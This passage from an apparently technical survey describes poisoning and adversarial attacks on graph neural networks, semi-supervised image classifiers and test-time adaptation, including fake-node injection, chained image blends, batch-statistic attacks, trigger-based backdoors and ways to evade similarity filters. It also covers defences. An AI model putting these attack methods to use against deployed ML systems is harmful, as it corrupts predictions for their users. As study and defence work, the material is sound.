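| *Let Graph be the Go Board* | Needs no surrogate model | Fixed |
| Chen and colleagues | Keeps fake nodes similar to their neighbours | Fixed |

Fake nodes that cause errors in a fixed model may still cause them after retraining, as Nettack's edge changes did, but a success rate measured on a fixed model does not show how well the nodes work as a poisoning attack.

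### Using gradients to choose the links

Some edge attacks don't carry over to new nodes. SGA, for example, searches a subgraph around a node, and a new node has no links from which to build one. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) suggests computing a gradient for every possible link between the new node and the existing ones, but notes that this takes a lot of time and memory on large graphs.

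MetaGIA adapts Metattack to poison a graph by inserting fake nodes. In the version that Liu, Zhao and colleagues use as a baseline, the attacker fixes the fake nodes' features in advance and optimises only their links. The attacker adds the fake nodes without links and then follows Metattack's procedure, but in each round scores only the missing links that involve a fake node and adds the one that raises the estimated test loss the most. Liu, Zhao and colleagues estimate the meta-gradient with a first-order approximation, which takes less computation.

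The one-weight model used earlier to explain Metattack shows why the attack has to account for training. The model predicts θx, and one training step on a labelled node with blended feature x gives θ = x/2. Suppose the labelled node and ten test nodes all have feature 1 and correct value 1, so the model predicts 1/2 for every test node. The attacker has one unlabelled fake node with feature −1, and linking it to one of these nodes makes that node's blended feature 0.

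If the attacker links the fake node to a test node, the test node's prediction falls to 0 and the other nine stay at 1/2. If the attacker links it to the labelled node, θ becomes 0 and all ten predictions fall to 0. The meta-gradients are 1/2 for the link to the test node and 5 for the link to the labelled node, so the attacker picks the more harmful link. With θ held fixed, the gradients would be 1/2 and 0, and the attacker would pick the link to the test node, which does less harm.

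In Liu, Zhao and colleagues' tests, MetaGIA did less damage on CiteSeer than a version of DICE limited to the fake nodes' links, and it ran out of memory on graphs with more than 10,000 nodes.

### Learning where to attach fake nodes

Liu, Zhao and colleagues' own attack, Curriculum Graph Poisoning, uses reinforcement learning to choose the links. "Curriculum" refers to training on easy tasks before hard ones. The attacker knows the graph but not the victim's model, and cannot control the fake nodes' features or labels. The features are the average of the existing features plus random noise, and the labels are random.

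1. The attacker trains a surrogate GCN on the clean graph and saves its weights.
2. A simple rule picks one of the fake nodes at random, and the policy being trained picks a second node, which can be real or fake. The attacker links the two.
3. The attacker resets the surrogate to the saved weights and trains it briefly on the altered graph, for at most a tenth as many rounds as in step 1.
4. The reward is the surrogate's loss of accuracy compared with the clean graph, measured against pseudo-labels.
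5. The attacker uses the rewards to update the policy, then repeats steps 2 to 4, in some versions starting with a small budget and increasing it.

Starting from saved weights avoids a full training run for every link. Picking the fake node at random also saves work, because the policy then chooses one node instead of a pair. Liu, Zhao and colleagues report that picking it at random hardly weakened the attack. The random choice can also follow the original distribution of node degrees, which makes the fake nodes harder to spot by counting links.

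The default budget was 5% extra nodes and 5% extra edges. On a graph the size of Kipf and Welling's Cora, that would be about 135 fake papers and 270 links. The table shows the accuracy of a GCN trained on each poisoned graph. The last column gives the attack variant that did the most damage on each graph. Amazon Photo and Amazon Computer are graphs of products that people buy together.

| Graph | No attack | Fake nodes, no links | Random links | DICE | Curriculum, best variant |
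|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 84.7% | 84.9% | 82.3% | 81.5% | 77.5% |
| CiteSeer | 76.1% | 77.1% | 73.3% | 72.3% | 69.4% |
| PubMed | 88.0% | 88.1% | 82.5% | 83.2% | 71.8% |
| Amazon Photo | 91.8% | 91.6% | 86.1% | 85.9% | 84.5% |
| Amazon Computer | 86.2% | 86.6% | 82.2% | 81.7% | 78.6% |

Fake nodes without links did not reduce accuracy. Random links accounted for about a third of the drop in accuracy on Cora and most of it on Amazon Photo, so the learned policy caused only part of each drop. The best variant also differed between graphs. The one that did best on PubMed was no better than random links on Cora and worse than random links on CiteSeer. On Amazon Computer, the margin of error for the clean accuracy was 7.5 points, about as large as the drop.

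Giving the attacker the true test labels did not strengthen the attack, which matches the results for label flips and Metattack.

GraphSAGE's accuracy fell more than the GCN's on all five graphs. On PubMed, it dropped from 89.8% to 62.5%, even though the attacker had trained the policy on a GCN. Under edge attacks, by contrast, GraphSAGE was the most robust undefended model on the citation graphs. One possible reason is that an added edge brings in the features of a real paper, while these fake nodes bring in random noise.

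Liu, Zhao and colleagues randomly rewired some of the graph's edges to test whether a policy can be reused when the graph changes. The attack usually still did damage when they rewired less than 6% of the edges. Above that level, the rewiring alone lowered accuracy about as much as the attack had on the original graph, so the test provides little evidence about larger changes.

The attack is much faster than NIPA, which would have needed an estimated 30 days or more on Amazon Photo. But on larger datasets, every poisoning method that Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried failed with errors.

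### Damage and detection

An attacker who can choose a fake node's features can do more damage by making them differ strongly from the target's, but this also makes the node easier to filter out.

Suppose a target node t has two features, one for each topic, and a GNN adds up the features of t and its neighbours and picks the topic with the larger total. Both t and its only neighbour have features (3, 1), so the totals are (6, 2) and t gets the first topic. If no feature may exceed 5, an attacker can add a fake neighbour with features (0, 5). This changes the totals to (6, 7), and the model misclassifies t.

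Now suppose the defender deletes every link between nodes whose features have a cosine similarity below 0.5. Cosine similarity is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The fake node's similarity to t is 0.32, so the defender deletes its link. Any other single fake node that changes the prediction also has a similarity below 0.5, so it would lose its link too. But two fake nodes with the features (2, 5) can change the prediction. Each has a similarity of 0.65, and together they bring the totals to (10, 12). The filter therefore raises the number of fake nodes the attack requires from one to two.

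Chen and colleagues prove a version of this trade-off. When an attacker replaces each added edge with a fake node and optimises its features, the fake node's similarity to the target never rises between steps and ends up lower than under the edge attack. A defender who removes links between dissimilar nodes can then make injection less harmful than the original edge attack. The proof about the defender assumes that a node's features exactly determine its class, which would make the filter much more reliable than it is on real data.

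The attacker can respond by making similarity part of the objective. Chen and colleagues' method, called HAO, minimises

L_atk − λ · (average similarity between each fake node and its neighbours)

where λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to blending in. They added HAO to several injection attacks, including TDGIA, a leading attack at the time. The next table shows the accuracy of the best defence of each kind. "Similarity defences" filter links or reduce their weight according to similarity. "Combined defences" add layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values, and adversarial training, which trains the model on deliberately altered inputs.

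| Graph | Similarity defence, no attack | Under TDGIA | Under TDGIA with HAO | Combined defence, TDGIA with HAO | Network without the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.7% | 83.4% | 57.0% | 79.5% | 61.8% |
| CiteSeer | 74.9% | 74.8% | 60.9% | 72.5% | 65.6% |
| Computers | 93.2% | 88.3% | 74.8% | 90.4% | 84.1% |
| OGBN-ArXiv | 70.8% | 64.5% | 49.4% | 63.6% | 52.5% |

The best similarity defence nearly neutralised the attack on Cora and CiteSeer when the attack did not use HAO. On all four datasets, adding HAO lowered the defence's accuracy below that of a network that ignores the graph. The combined defences recovered most of the lost accuracy.

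HAO helps mainly against defenses that filter by similarity. Across all the models that Chen and colleagues tested on Cora, adding HAO to TDGIA lowered average accuracy only from 66.9% to 65.2%. Giving more weight to similarity made the attack slightly weaker against an undefended GCN.

All these results are for fixed models in the inductive setting, so they don't show how large the trade-off is under poisoning. There, the defender might have no clean graph for setting the similarity threshold, and the attacker may be able to succeed by changing the learned weights, without linking to the target.

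### Fake users in private graph learning

Filtering is especially difficult when honest users also send distorted data. In locally private graph learning, users don't trust the server, so each user's device adds random noise to their features before sending them. The server averages over neighbours to cancel much of the noise, then trains a GNN. A parameter ε sets the level of privacy. Changing a user's true data can change the probability of any given report by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means more noise.

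He and colleagues describe their attack on such systems as the first of its kind. With the default noise method, the piecewise mechanism, a feature with a true value between −1 and 1 can produce any report between −s and s, where

s = (e^(ε/2) + 1) / (e^(ε/2) − 1)

A fake user skips the noise and sends s or −s, the most extreme values the server accepts. For a single reported feature, s is about 4 when ε is 1 and about 400 when ε is 0.01, so stronger privacy (a smaller ε) lets a fake user send more extreme values. In one of the experiments, the attack lowered accuracy by an average of 3 points at ε = 1 and 8.4 points at ε = 0.01.

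The attacker knows the noise method but nothing about the targets' features, labels or friends, and adds only one link to each target. By default, 9% of genuine users are targets and there are 0.8 fake users per target, which on Cora means 244 targets and 195 fake users. The attacker also links fake users to each other at random, just often enough to keep the graph's average degree unchanged.

The table shows accuracy on the targets at ε = 0.01. LastFM, Facebook and Twitch are social networks.

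| Graph | Average degree | GCN, before | GCN, after | GraphSAGE, before | GraphSAGE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 2.7 | 76.4% | 62.9% | 71.9% | 55.2% |
| Cora | 3.9 | 84.2% | 66.1% | 82.7% | 62.3% |
| PubMed | 4.5 | 81.4% | 74.3% | 78.5% | 55.0% |
| LastFM | 7.3 | 89.2% | 79.1% | 81.8% | 54.8% |
| Facebook | 15.2 | 89.1% | 81.2% | 83.3% | 73.9% |
| Twitch | 16.2 | 61.2% | 58.4% | 61.8% | 56.5% |

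GraphSAGE again lost more accuracy than the GCN on every graph. Its losses were smallest on the two graphs with the highest average degree, where one fake node is a small fraction of a node's neighbours.

He and colleagues tried to detect the attack by measuring homophily, dividing the graph into communities and clustering the features, but none of these checks worked. They attribute this to the small scale of the changes, although the fake users amounted to 7.2% of the genuine ones, more than in Liu, Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Another possible reason is that the privacy noise had already made honest neighbours look dissimilar.

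A more specific check might work better, because all the fake users report on the same features to increase the damage. If each user reports only one feature, about two honest Cora users would report on any given feature, while all 195 fake users would report on the same one. With the piecewise mechanism, honest users' reports would also almost never equal exactly s or −s. The attacker could vary the features and values to avoid such checks, but according to He and colleagues' analysis, using different features would reduce the damage.

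He, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a defence called VERITAS in *Trust-But-Verify*. Each user rates every other user from 0 to 5, where 0 means no link and 5 means the highest trust. Each user's device randomly changes some ratings for privacy before sending them to the server. The server keeps a link only if both users report one, and it removes users who rate others much higher than others rate them. This assumes that fake users will claim high trust to gain influence, while their targets will give them low ratings.

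With 1% fake users, VERITAS raised accuracy under attack by 3.9 to 6.5 points across four graphs and two GNNs. For GraphSAGE on Cora, accuracy rose from 69.2% to 75.7%. The baseline is an undefended model under attack, so these figures do not measure how much of the lost accuracy VERITAS restored.

It is also unclear whether VERITAS works by catching fake users. At the default privacy setting, about 3.3% of the ratings between unlinked users change from 0 to a positive number. On Cora, each user would have about four real links and about 170 false ones reported by one side or the other. The suspicion score averages over all these links. A fake user with four real links and a gap of four levels on each would score about 0.09, but the random ratings alone would typically move an honest user's score by about 0.25. The rule that both users must report a link would remove nearly all the false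 links, so some of the gain may come from removing privacy noise. In the experiments, leaving out the whole pruning stage reduced accuracy the most, but that stage includes both the score and the two-sided rule, so this result does not separate their effects.

An attacker who knew about VERITAS could also give everyone low ratings, which would keep the suspicion score near zero.

### Unlabelled images

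Images have no natural links, but in Carlini's attack, a chain of unlabelled blends carries a wrong label to the target through the model's own pseudo-labels. If x* is the target and x′ is a correctly labelled image of the class the attacker wants, the blends are:

x_α = (1 − α) x′ + α x*

At α = 0 the blend is the labelled image x′, and at α = 1 it is the target. The model first gives the label of x′ to the blends closest to x′, and training on those pseudo-labels leads it to give the next blends the same label. In one run, the model learned the label of x′ within about 10 rounds of training and gave it to the target after about 80.

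The spacing of the blends matters because a large gap can stop the label from spreading. Carlini tried eleven densities, and the best was

ρ(α) = 1.5 − α

One version of the attack inserts unlabelled blends of a labelled image and a target image, placing them three times as densely near the labelled image as near the target. With 0.1% of the unlabelled data poisoned, or about 50 images on CIFAR-10, this density succeeded in seven of eight attempts, compared with four of eight for even spacing. A density of (1 − α)², where α runs from 0 at the labelled image to 1 at the target, puts very few blends near the target and never succeeded at that poisoning rate. The wrong label typically spread to about α = 0.9 and stopped there.

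The next table gives the number of successes in eight attempts for three leading methods of the time. An attempt succeeds only if the model gives the target the label the attacker chose. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers. The models had 40 labelled images on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. STL-10 has 1,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled images.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.1% | CIFAR-10, 0.5% | SVHN, 0.1% | SVHN, 0.5% | STL-10, 0.1% | STL-10, 0.5% |
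|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 5 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| UDA | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6 | not tested | not tested |
| FixMatch | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

Overall, the attack succeeded 67% of the time with 0.1% of the data poisoned and 91% of the time with 0.5%. The poisoned models were as accurate as clean ones on other images, so the victim would have had no drop in accuracy to notice.

Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. In a larger test, Carlini trained 1,600 FixMatch models on CIFAR-10 with less data and shorter training, and the attack succeeded in 51% of them. The success rate varied widely with the label the attacker chose, reaching 85% in some cases for a bird or a cat, compared with 25% for a horse.

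More accurate training methods were more vulnerable. The attack rarely worked on four older methods with an accuracy of about 60%, and it worked less often on the three newer ones when Carlini deliberately made them less accurate. He suggests that better methods extract more information from unlabelled data, including the poisoned part. When the number of labels on CIFAR-10 was increased from 40 to 4,000, successful attacks fell from five to one for MixMatch and from five to two for UDA, but stayed at seven for FixMatch.

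To succeed reliably, the attacker needs to know at least one labelled image. Without this, the attack on FixMatch succeeded in four of eight attempts on CIFAR-10, even with 1% of the data poisoned. Simple blends can look odd to a human reviewer, so Carlini used an image generator to create more natural intermediate images. This version succeeded in nine of ten attempts with 1% of the data poisoned.

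### How far the image attack is transductive

Carlini took each target from the test set and inserted it into the unlabelled training data. The setting is transductive for that one image, because the model trains on it without its label and then classifies it. The other test images stay out of training, and the finished model can classify any new image, so the system as a whole is inductive. The (1 − α)² density failed, which shows that having the target in the training data is not enough and that the target also needs other poisoned images close to it.

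### Detecting the chain of images

Simple blends are easy to detect because they lie on a straight line in the space of pixel values. Carlini found them in under ten minutes on one graphics card. He also found them by grouping similar images, but he expects that an attacker could evade this second method by shifting the images or changing their colours.

In his main defence, the defender records the model's predictions after every round of training. Many other images influence the prediction for an ordinary unlabelled image, while the prediction for each image in the poisoned chain depends mostly on its neighbours in the chain. If one image's prediction changes and another's changes in the same way one round later, the defender treats the first as having influenced the second. For each image, the defender then averages the mismatch with its five closest matches and treats a very low average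 as suspicious.

On CIFAR-10 with 0.2% of the data poisoned, the average was about 0.02 for clean images and below 0.0002 for every poisoned one. The defence separated the two groups perfectly whenever the attack had worked. When the attack had failed, the defence still found all the poisoned images but also flagged 0.1% of the clean ones. The clean images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates, which also influence each other strongly.

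The defence doubles the computation needed for training, because the victim trains once to find the poisoned images and again without them. Carlini expects future attacks to defeat it. An attacker could try to make the poisoned images depend on more of the clean data, but the experiments did not include such an adaptive attack.

### Later attacks on unlabelled images

*Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Connor and Emanuele, 2022) describes follow-up work that moved from single targets to backdoors. The paper's own attack adds a visible pattern to the corners of some unlabelled images from one class. After training, the model assigns that class to other images with the same pattern. Poisoning 500 images, or 1% of CIFAR-10, gave an average success rate of up to 96.9% against FixMatch. The attacker doesn't need to know the target in advance,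 so this attack depends less on transduction than Carlini's.

Connor and Emanuele also blend images, but to influence which pseudo-labels the model gives to the poisoned images as a group, rather than to carry one label to one target as Carlini does. The attacker has to consider these pseudo-labels because FixMatch trains only on the ones predicted with high confidence.

Yan and colleagues found that a simple attack of this kind rarely succeeded. Connor and Emanuele later showed that it can work very well in some settings, and stressed that the pattern has to survive the heavy distortions FixMatch applies to images during training. Shejwalkar and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion about the pattern in 2022.

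## Attacks on models that adapt to each test batch

Test-time adaptation keeps adjusting an image classifier after it has been trained in the usual inductive way and deployed. For each batch of unlabelled images that users submit, the system first updates the model on the batch and then classifies the images in it. This helps when the new images differ from the training images, for example because of fog or blur. It also means that every test image automatically enters the training data, whereas in Carlini's attack the attacker had to put the target image there.

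Wu, Jia and colleagues, in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), classify test-time adaptation as transductive learning and note that predictions within a batch are no longer independent. One user can therefore change another user's prediction without altering that user's image or the original training data.

### How one input changes another's result

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers. For each channel, which is one internal feature of the network, such a layer subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ:

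z_out = (z − μ) / σ

A conventional model uses the mean and standard deviation recorded during training. The simplest form of test-time adaptation, called TeBN, recomputes both from the current batch.

Suppose a batch of five images has the values (1, 0, −1, 0, 0) in one channel, and the target is the image with the value 1. The mean is 0 and the variance is 0.4, so the target's normalized value is 1/0.63, or about +1.58. Now suppose an attacker controls the last two images and alters them so that their values are 5. The mean rises to 2 and the variance to 6.4, and the target's normalized value becomes (1 − 2)/2.53, or about −0.40. If a ReLU step follows, it outputs 0 for the target instead of 1.58. If the model had used the recorded training statistics, the attacker's images would not have affected the target's value.

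The attacker controls 40% of this batch, but a smaller share with more extreme values can have the same effect. If the attacker controls ten images in a batch of 200 and the other values average 0, the target's value of 1 turns negative once the attacker's values exceed 20. A deep network also has dozens of these layers, and each passes its distorted output to the next.

Most adaptation methods also update some of the weights. TENT, a widely used method, takes a gradient step that lowers the entropy of the model's predictions. Entropy measures uncertainty and is highest when the model assigns every class the same probability. Lowering it makes the model more confident in its current prediction, even if that prediction is wrong.

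An attacker can also exploit adaptation that lowers the entropy of the model's predictions. Suppose a two-class model converts a score into a probability with the logistic function and predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. Adaptation can change only a shift that the model adds to every score. The target has a score of 0.2, and the attacker's input has a score of −1.5. Entropy falls as a score moves away from zero, so the target pulls the shift up and the attacker's input pulls it down about 4.5 times as hard. After enough steps, the target's score becomes negative and the model assigns it to the negative class.

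An attack on the normalisation statistics affects only the current batch, because the model recomputes them for every batch, whereas an attack on the weight updates also affects later batches unless the operator resets the weights.

### The Distribution Invading Attack

Wu and colleagues' attack, the Distribution Invading Attack (DIA), adds a small number of malicious images to a batch. It solves this bilevel problem:

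minimise L( f(·; θ*(B)) ) over the malicious images B_mal

subject to B = B_mal ∪ B_benign, and θ*(B) = the model after adapting to B

In a targeted attack, L is small when the adapted model gives the target the attacker's chosen wrong label. The problem has the same structure as Metattack's, but the victim's "training" is usually a single gradient step. Wu and colleagues found they could ignore this step and model only the change in the normalisation statistics. The attacker can then adjust the malicious pixels by ordinary gradient descent, without knowing which adaptation method the victim uses.

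The DIA experiments used CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, which are standard image datasets with added corruptions such as noise, snow and fog. Each batch had 200 images, and the attacker picked a random target and a random wrong label in each trial. The table shows how often the target received that label. The last column gives the lowest success rate among six adaptation methods.

| Dataset | Malicious share | TeBN | TENT | Lowest of six |
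|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 5% | 25.9% | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 10% | 55.5% | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20% | 92.8% | 83.9% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10% | 93.7% | 72.8% | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet-C | 2.5% | 80.8% | 75.7% | 57.9% |
| ImageNet-C | 5% | 99.5% | 98.7% | 92.8% |

Ten malicious images were enough for a high success rate on ImageNet-C, while CIFAR-10-C required about 40. Wu and colleagues suspect that models with more normalisation layers are easier to attack. On CIFAR-10-C with TeBN and 40 malicious images, the attack succeeded 92.8% of the time against a network with 28 such layers and 79.1% against one with 16. The two networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

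The same method can lower accuracy across the benign images. With 10% malicious images on ImageNet-C, the error on benign images rose from 47.8% to 79.0% under TeBN. To avoid notice, an attacker can add a term to L that preserves the other predictions. On CIFAR-10-C, this kept the loss of accuracy on other images to about 2%, while the targeted attack still succeeded more than 75% of the time.

By default, the malicious images can contain any valid pixel values, so they may look strange. Limiting each pixel change to an almost invisible 8/255 weakened the attack, but it still succeeded nearly 100% of the time on ImageNet-C when 32 of the 200 images in a batch were malicious.

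Wu and colleagues tried three remedies, one of which was to start from an adversarially trained model. On ImageNet-C, this cut the attack's success rate by about 80% when the attacker used eight malicious images, but attacks with 32 malicious images still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

Another remedy mixes the batch statistics with those recorded in training. Suppose the training statistics in the five-image example were a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.4. If the training statistics get a weight of 60%, the mixed statistics under attack are a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 2.8. The target's value becomes +0.12, so its sign is preserved but most of its magnitude is lost. On ImageNet-C, this weighting reduced the success rate of attacks using 20 malicious images to about 20% when the model was also adversarially trained. A larger weight on the training statistics lowered accuracy on corrupted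 images because the model adapted less.

The third remedy uses only training statistics in the last few layers, where the attack distorts the batch statistics most. Combining the two changes to the statistics reduced the attack's success rate by about 50% for a standard model and 40% for an adversarially trained one, with almost no loss of accuracy. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could overcome these defences by adding more images. Adapting to each image separately would remove the dependence between users, but they note that such methods usually perform worse.

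### Attackers who know less

DIA assumes that the attacker knows the model's current weights and can see every image in the batch, as a malicious insider might. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that this exaggerates the risk. The weights are on the operator's server and change with each batch, and an ordinary user can't see what others submit. An attacker who can see the benign images may also tailor the malicious ones to disrupt that batch's statistics, so a successful attack is weak evidence that the weights can be corrupted.

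Their own attacker knows only the original model, which may be a public download, and the responses to the attacker's own queries. The attack has three parts:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate to match the responses, so that it follows the victim's changing weights.
2. The attacker alters some images of their own, while keeping their statistics inside the network close to those of clean images. This makes the effect more likely to transfer to images the attacker has never seen.
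3. The attacker optimises the altered images for one of two objectives. The high-entropy objective gives the true class a probability near zero and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes. The low-entropy objective makes the model confident in a wrong class, and it varies the wrong class so that no single one dominates.

The table shows error rates on the benign images in CIFAR-10-C when the attacker's images arrive evenly over time. TePA is an earlier attack that originally poisoned the model before adaptation began. Su and colleagues modified both TePA and DIA to fit their restricted setting.

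| Attack | TENT | EATA | SAR | CoTTA | ROID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 18.0% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 16.4% |
| DIA, adapted | 26.0% | 18.9% | 19.5% | 17.7% | 17.8% |
| TePA, adapted | 33.8% | 23.4% | 19.5% | 16.6% | 18.8% |
| Low entropy | 54.1% | 45.2% | 26.8% | 18.1% | 19.1% |
| High entropy | 73.9% | 29.7% | 24.6% | 17.5% | 17.0% |

DIA did little damage when adapted to work without access to other users' images. This version was at a disadvantage, however, because half of the attacker's images had to substitute for the benign ones.

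Vulnerability depended heavily on the adaptation method. TENT updates on every image and was very vulnerable. EATA and SAR skip high-entropy images. This explains why the high-entropy attack was much weaker against EATA than against TENT, while the low-entropy attack still worked. CoTTA and ROID, which average the weights over time, were hardly affected by any attack. Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation methods are more robust than earlier work suggested, but that is clearly not true of TENT.

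A separate experiment shows that making the effect transfer to unseen images was harder for the attacker than working without the victim's current weights. Without an attack, the average error of TENT, EATA and SAR on CIFAR-10-C was about 19%. The low-entropy attack raised it to 42.0% using the surrogate and 45.5% using the victim's actual weights, so hiding the current weights gave little protection. Without the constraint on the images' internal statistics, the attack raised the error only to 23.5%, even with the actual weights.

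An operator also has to compare the attacked model with one that doesn't adapt. On CIFAR-10-C, the unadapted model's error was 43.8%, so the high-entropy attack made TENT much less accurate than the unadapted model. On ImageNet-C, the unadapted model's error was 82.1%, while the highest error of any adapted model under the same kind of evenly spaced attack was 78.0%, so turning off adaptation would have reduced accuracy more than the attack did. This comparison covers only overall accuracy and doesn't measure the risk to a user whose image is the target of an attack.

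The attacker can harm victims without sharing a batch with them. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) extends the restricted attack to federated learning, in which each device adapts its own copy of a model and a server averages the updates. The attacker controls one device and sees only the averaged model that the server sends out. The attacker uses past versions of this model to estimate the other devices' next update, adds the effect of a candidate set of poisoned images, and optimises the images against the predicted result. Iftee and colleagues report substantial losses on honest devices, which the damage reaches through the averaged weights.

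### Changing only selected predictions

If an attack pushes many predictions towards one label, the operator can notice that the model predicts that class unusually often, even without true labels to measure accuracy. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, designed an attack to avoid this detection. It changes the prediction only for inputs that contain a trigger, such as a small patch or a wave pattern, and leaves other predictions roughly as they were. The result resembles a backdoor, but the attacker creates it through the test batch and needs no access to the original training.

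The attacker knows the original model but not the adaptation method or other users' inputs. To prepare, the attacker repeatedly divides a private set of images into three groups that simulate a shared batch. Images in the first group carry the trigger and stand in for victims' images, those in the second carry the perturbations the attacker is optimising, and those in the third stand in for ordinary users' images. One loss pushes the model to give the triggered images the attacker's chosen label, and another penalises changes to its predictions for the ordinary images. In the real attack, the attacker submits only the perturbed images. The trigger has to reach the victim's input some other way, for example as a sticker on an object that the victim photographs.

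The next table shows how often a victim using TENT gave triggered images the attacker's label. Nguyen and Nguyen adapted two earlier attacks to the task, one by Su and colleagues and another called FCA.

| Dataset | Trigger | No attack | Su and colleagues, adapted | FCA, adapted | Nguyen and Nguyen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Wave pattern | 2.9% | 25.4% | 54.8% | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10-C | Patch | 2.8% | 32.7% | 50.8% | 79.3% |
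| CIFAR-100-C | Wave pattern | 0.1% | 30.2% | 45.8% | 66.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Patch | 0.9% | 64.8% | 73.0% | 88.0% |
| ImageNet-C | Wave pattern | 0.0% | 49.5% | 92.1% | 96.8% |
| ImageNet-C | Patch | 0.1% | 32.7% | 84.2% | 92.3% |

The attack and stealth losses conflicted in 99.9% of optimisation steps. On CIFAR-10-C with the wave pattern, adding the two losses gave a success rate of 37.7%. Nguyen and Nguyen's method, which prioritises the attack loss, reached 91.0%, compared with 87.4% when they ignored stealth.

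The evidence for stealth is mixed. The distribution of predicted labels stayed much closer to normal than under FCA. But the method scored about the same as the version not designed for stealth on the two other stealth measures, which track changes in the model's uncertainty and in its consistency on distorted copies of an image.

Skipping high-entropy images does not stop this attack, because the perturbed images have lower entropy than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10-C with the wave pattern, the success rate was 90.2% against EATA and 95.9% against SAR. The MedBN defence replaces the batch mean with the median, which extreme values affect less. In the five-image example, the attacker's two images raise the mean from 0 to 2 but the median only from 0 to 1. The attack still succeeded about 80% of the time against MedBN.

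Averaging the weights over time was a better defence, as it had been in Su and colleagues' tests. Against CoTTA, the attack's success rate fell to about 13%. But the success rate rose to about 41% when the attacker also blurred, cropped and flipped the perturbed images. Nguyen and Nguyen had not optimised the attack against weight averaging, so an attack designed for that purpose might do better.

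### When training on the test batch can protect a model

Other researchers have tried to use the altered test inputs to protect a model whose training data are clean.

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove a guarantee that holds for any test inputs. The learner trains a classifier h on n labelled samples. An attacker who knows h, the training data and the algorithm then replaces any number of the n ordinary test samples with arbitrary inputs. The learner uses the unlabelled test set to decide which inputs to classify and which to reject.

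The learner must be able to reject inputs, because no learner can reliably label inputs that are unlike anything in its training data. It must also see the test set, because otherwise an attacker who finds one input that the learner accepts and h misclassifies could fill the test set with copies of it.

The algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Search the class of allowed rules for one that agrees with h on all the training samples but disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test inputs.
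2. Reject every input on which the two rules disagree.
3. Repeat with the remaining inputs until no such rule exists.

The proof assumes that the correct rule belongs to the class. If h misclassified more than a fraction ε of the test inputs without rejecting them, the correct rule would meet the condition in step 1, and the algorithm could not have stopped. Rejectron also rarely rejects ordinary test samples, because they come from the same distribution as the training samples and it never rejects a region that contains a training sample.

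Suppose the correct rule labels numbers positive if they lie in some unknown interval and negative otherwise, and all the training samples are negative. The classifier h then labels everything negative. If the attacker places 300 of 1,000 test inputs in a gap between two training samples, an interval inside that gap would fit the training data and label all 300 positive. With ε at 5%, Rejectron rejects these inputs. If the attacker placed 30 inputs there instead, Rejectron would accept them, but even if h misclassified all 30, the error would be 3%.

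With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of test inputs that the learner accepts and misclassifies is at most ε\*, and so is the share of the original test samples that it would reject:

ε\* = √( (2d/n) · log₂ 2n ) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

Here d is the VC dimension, which is 2 for intervals. With δ at 1%, ε\* is about 7.6% for 10,000 samples and 0.9% for a million. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general, because the sum of errors and false rejections cannot shrink faster than √(d/n).

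The guarantee doesn't limit how many altered inputs the learner rejects, so if an attacker alters 30% of the test set, the learner may reject all of that 30%. But the attacker can't make it reject many inputs from other users, because the bound on false rejections still applies. Unlike in the adaptation methods that DIA attacks, the test set can't corrupt h, because the learner has already trained it. The proof also covers an attacker who adds correctly labeled training samples, but not one who adds mislabeled samples.

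Neural networks usually have such a large VC dimension that ε\* exceeds 100%, so the bound is uninformative for them. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested URejectron, a version of the algorithm that doesn't use labels, with a neural network on photographs of traffic signs. It rejected the altered images from one standard attack but accepted those from another, which caused many errors. It also rejected all images that were only slightly brighter than usual.

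### The Greedy Model Space Attack

Chen and colleagues (not the group that developed HAO) also examined defences that update the network itself. These defences had seemed very robust, partly because researchers had tested them with attacks designed for fixed models. To defeat such a defence, the attacker has to find altered images that fool the model after it has trained on them.

The fixed point attack alters the images to fool the current model, runs the defence on the altered images, attacks the resulting model, and repeats. This process can cycle between the same models. Suppose brightening the images fools model A and darkening them fools model B, but training on bright images produces B and training on dark ones produces A. The attacker brightens the images to fool A and gets B, then darkens them to fool B and gets A again.

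The Greedy Model Space Attack (GMSA) keeps all the earlier models. In this example, it would look for a change that fools both A and B, such as a particular pattern of noise. An input that fools several models often fools similar ones too, so the change is more likely to work on the next model. The steps are:

1. Start a collection with the model as it was before adaptation.
2. Alter the test images, within a fixed limit per pixel, to fool the models in the collection. One version of the attack maximises the average loss over these models, and another maximises the smallest loss.
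3. Run the defence on the altered images and add the resulting model to the collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then use the altered images that did the most damage to the model trained on them.

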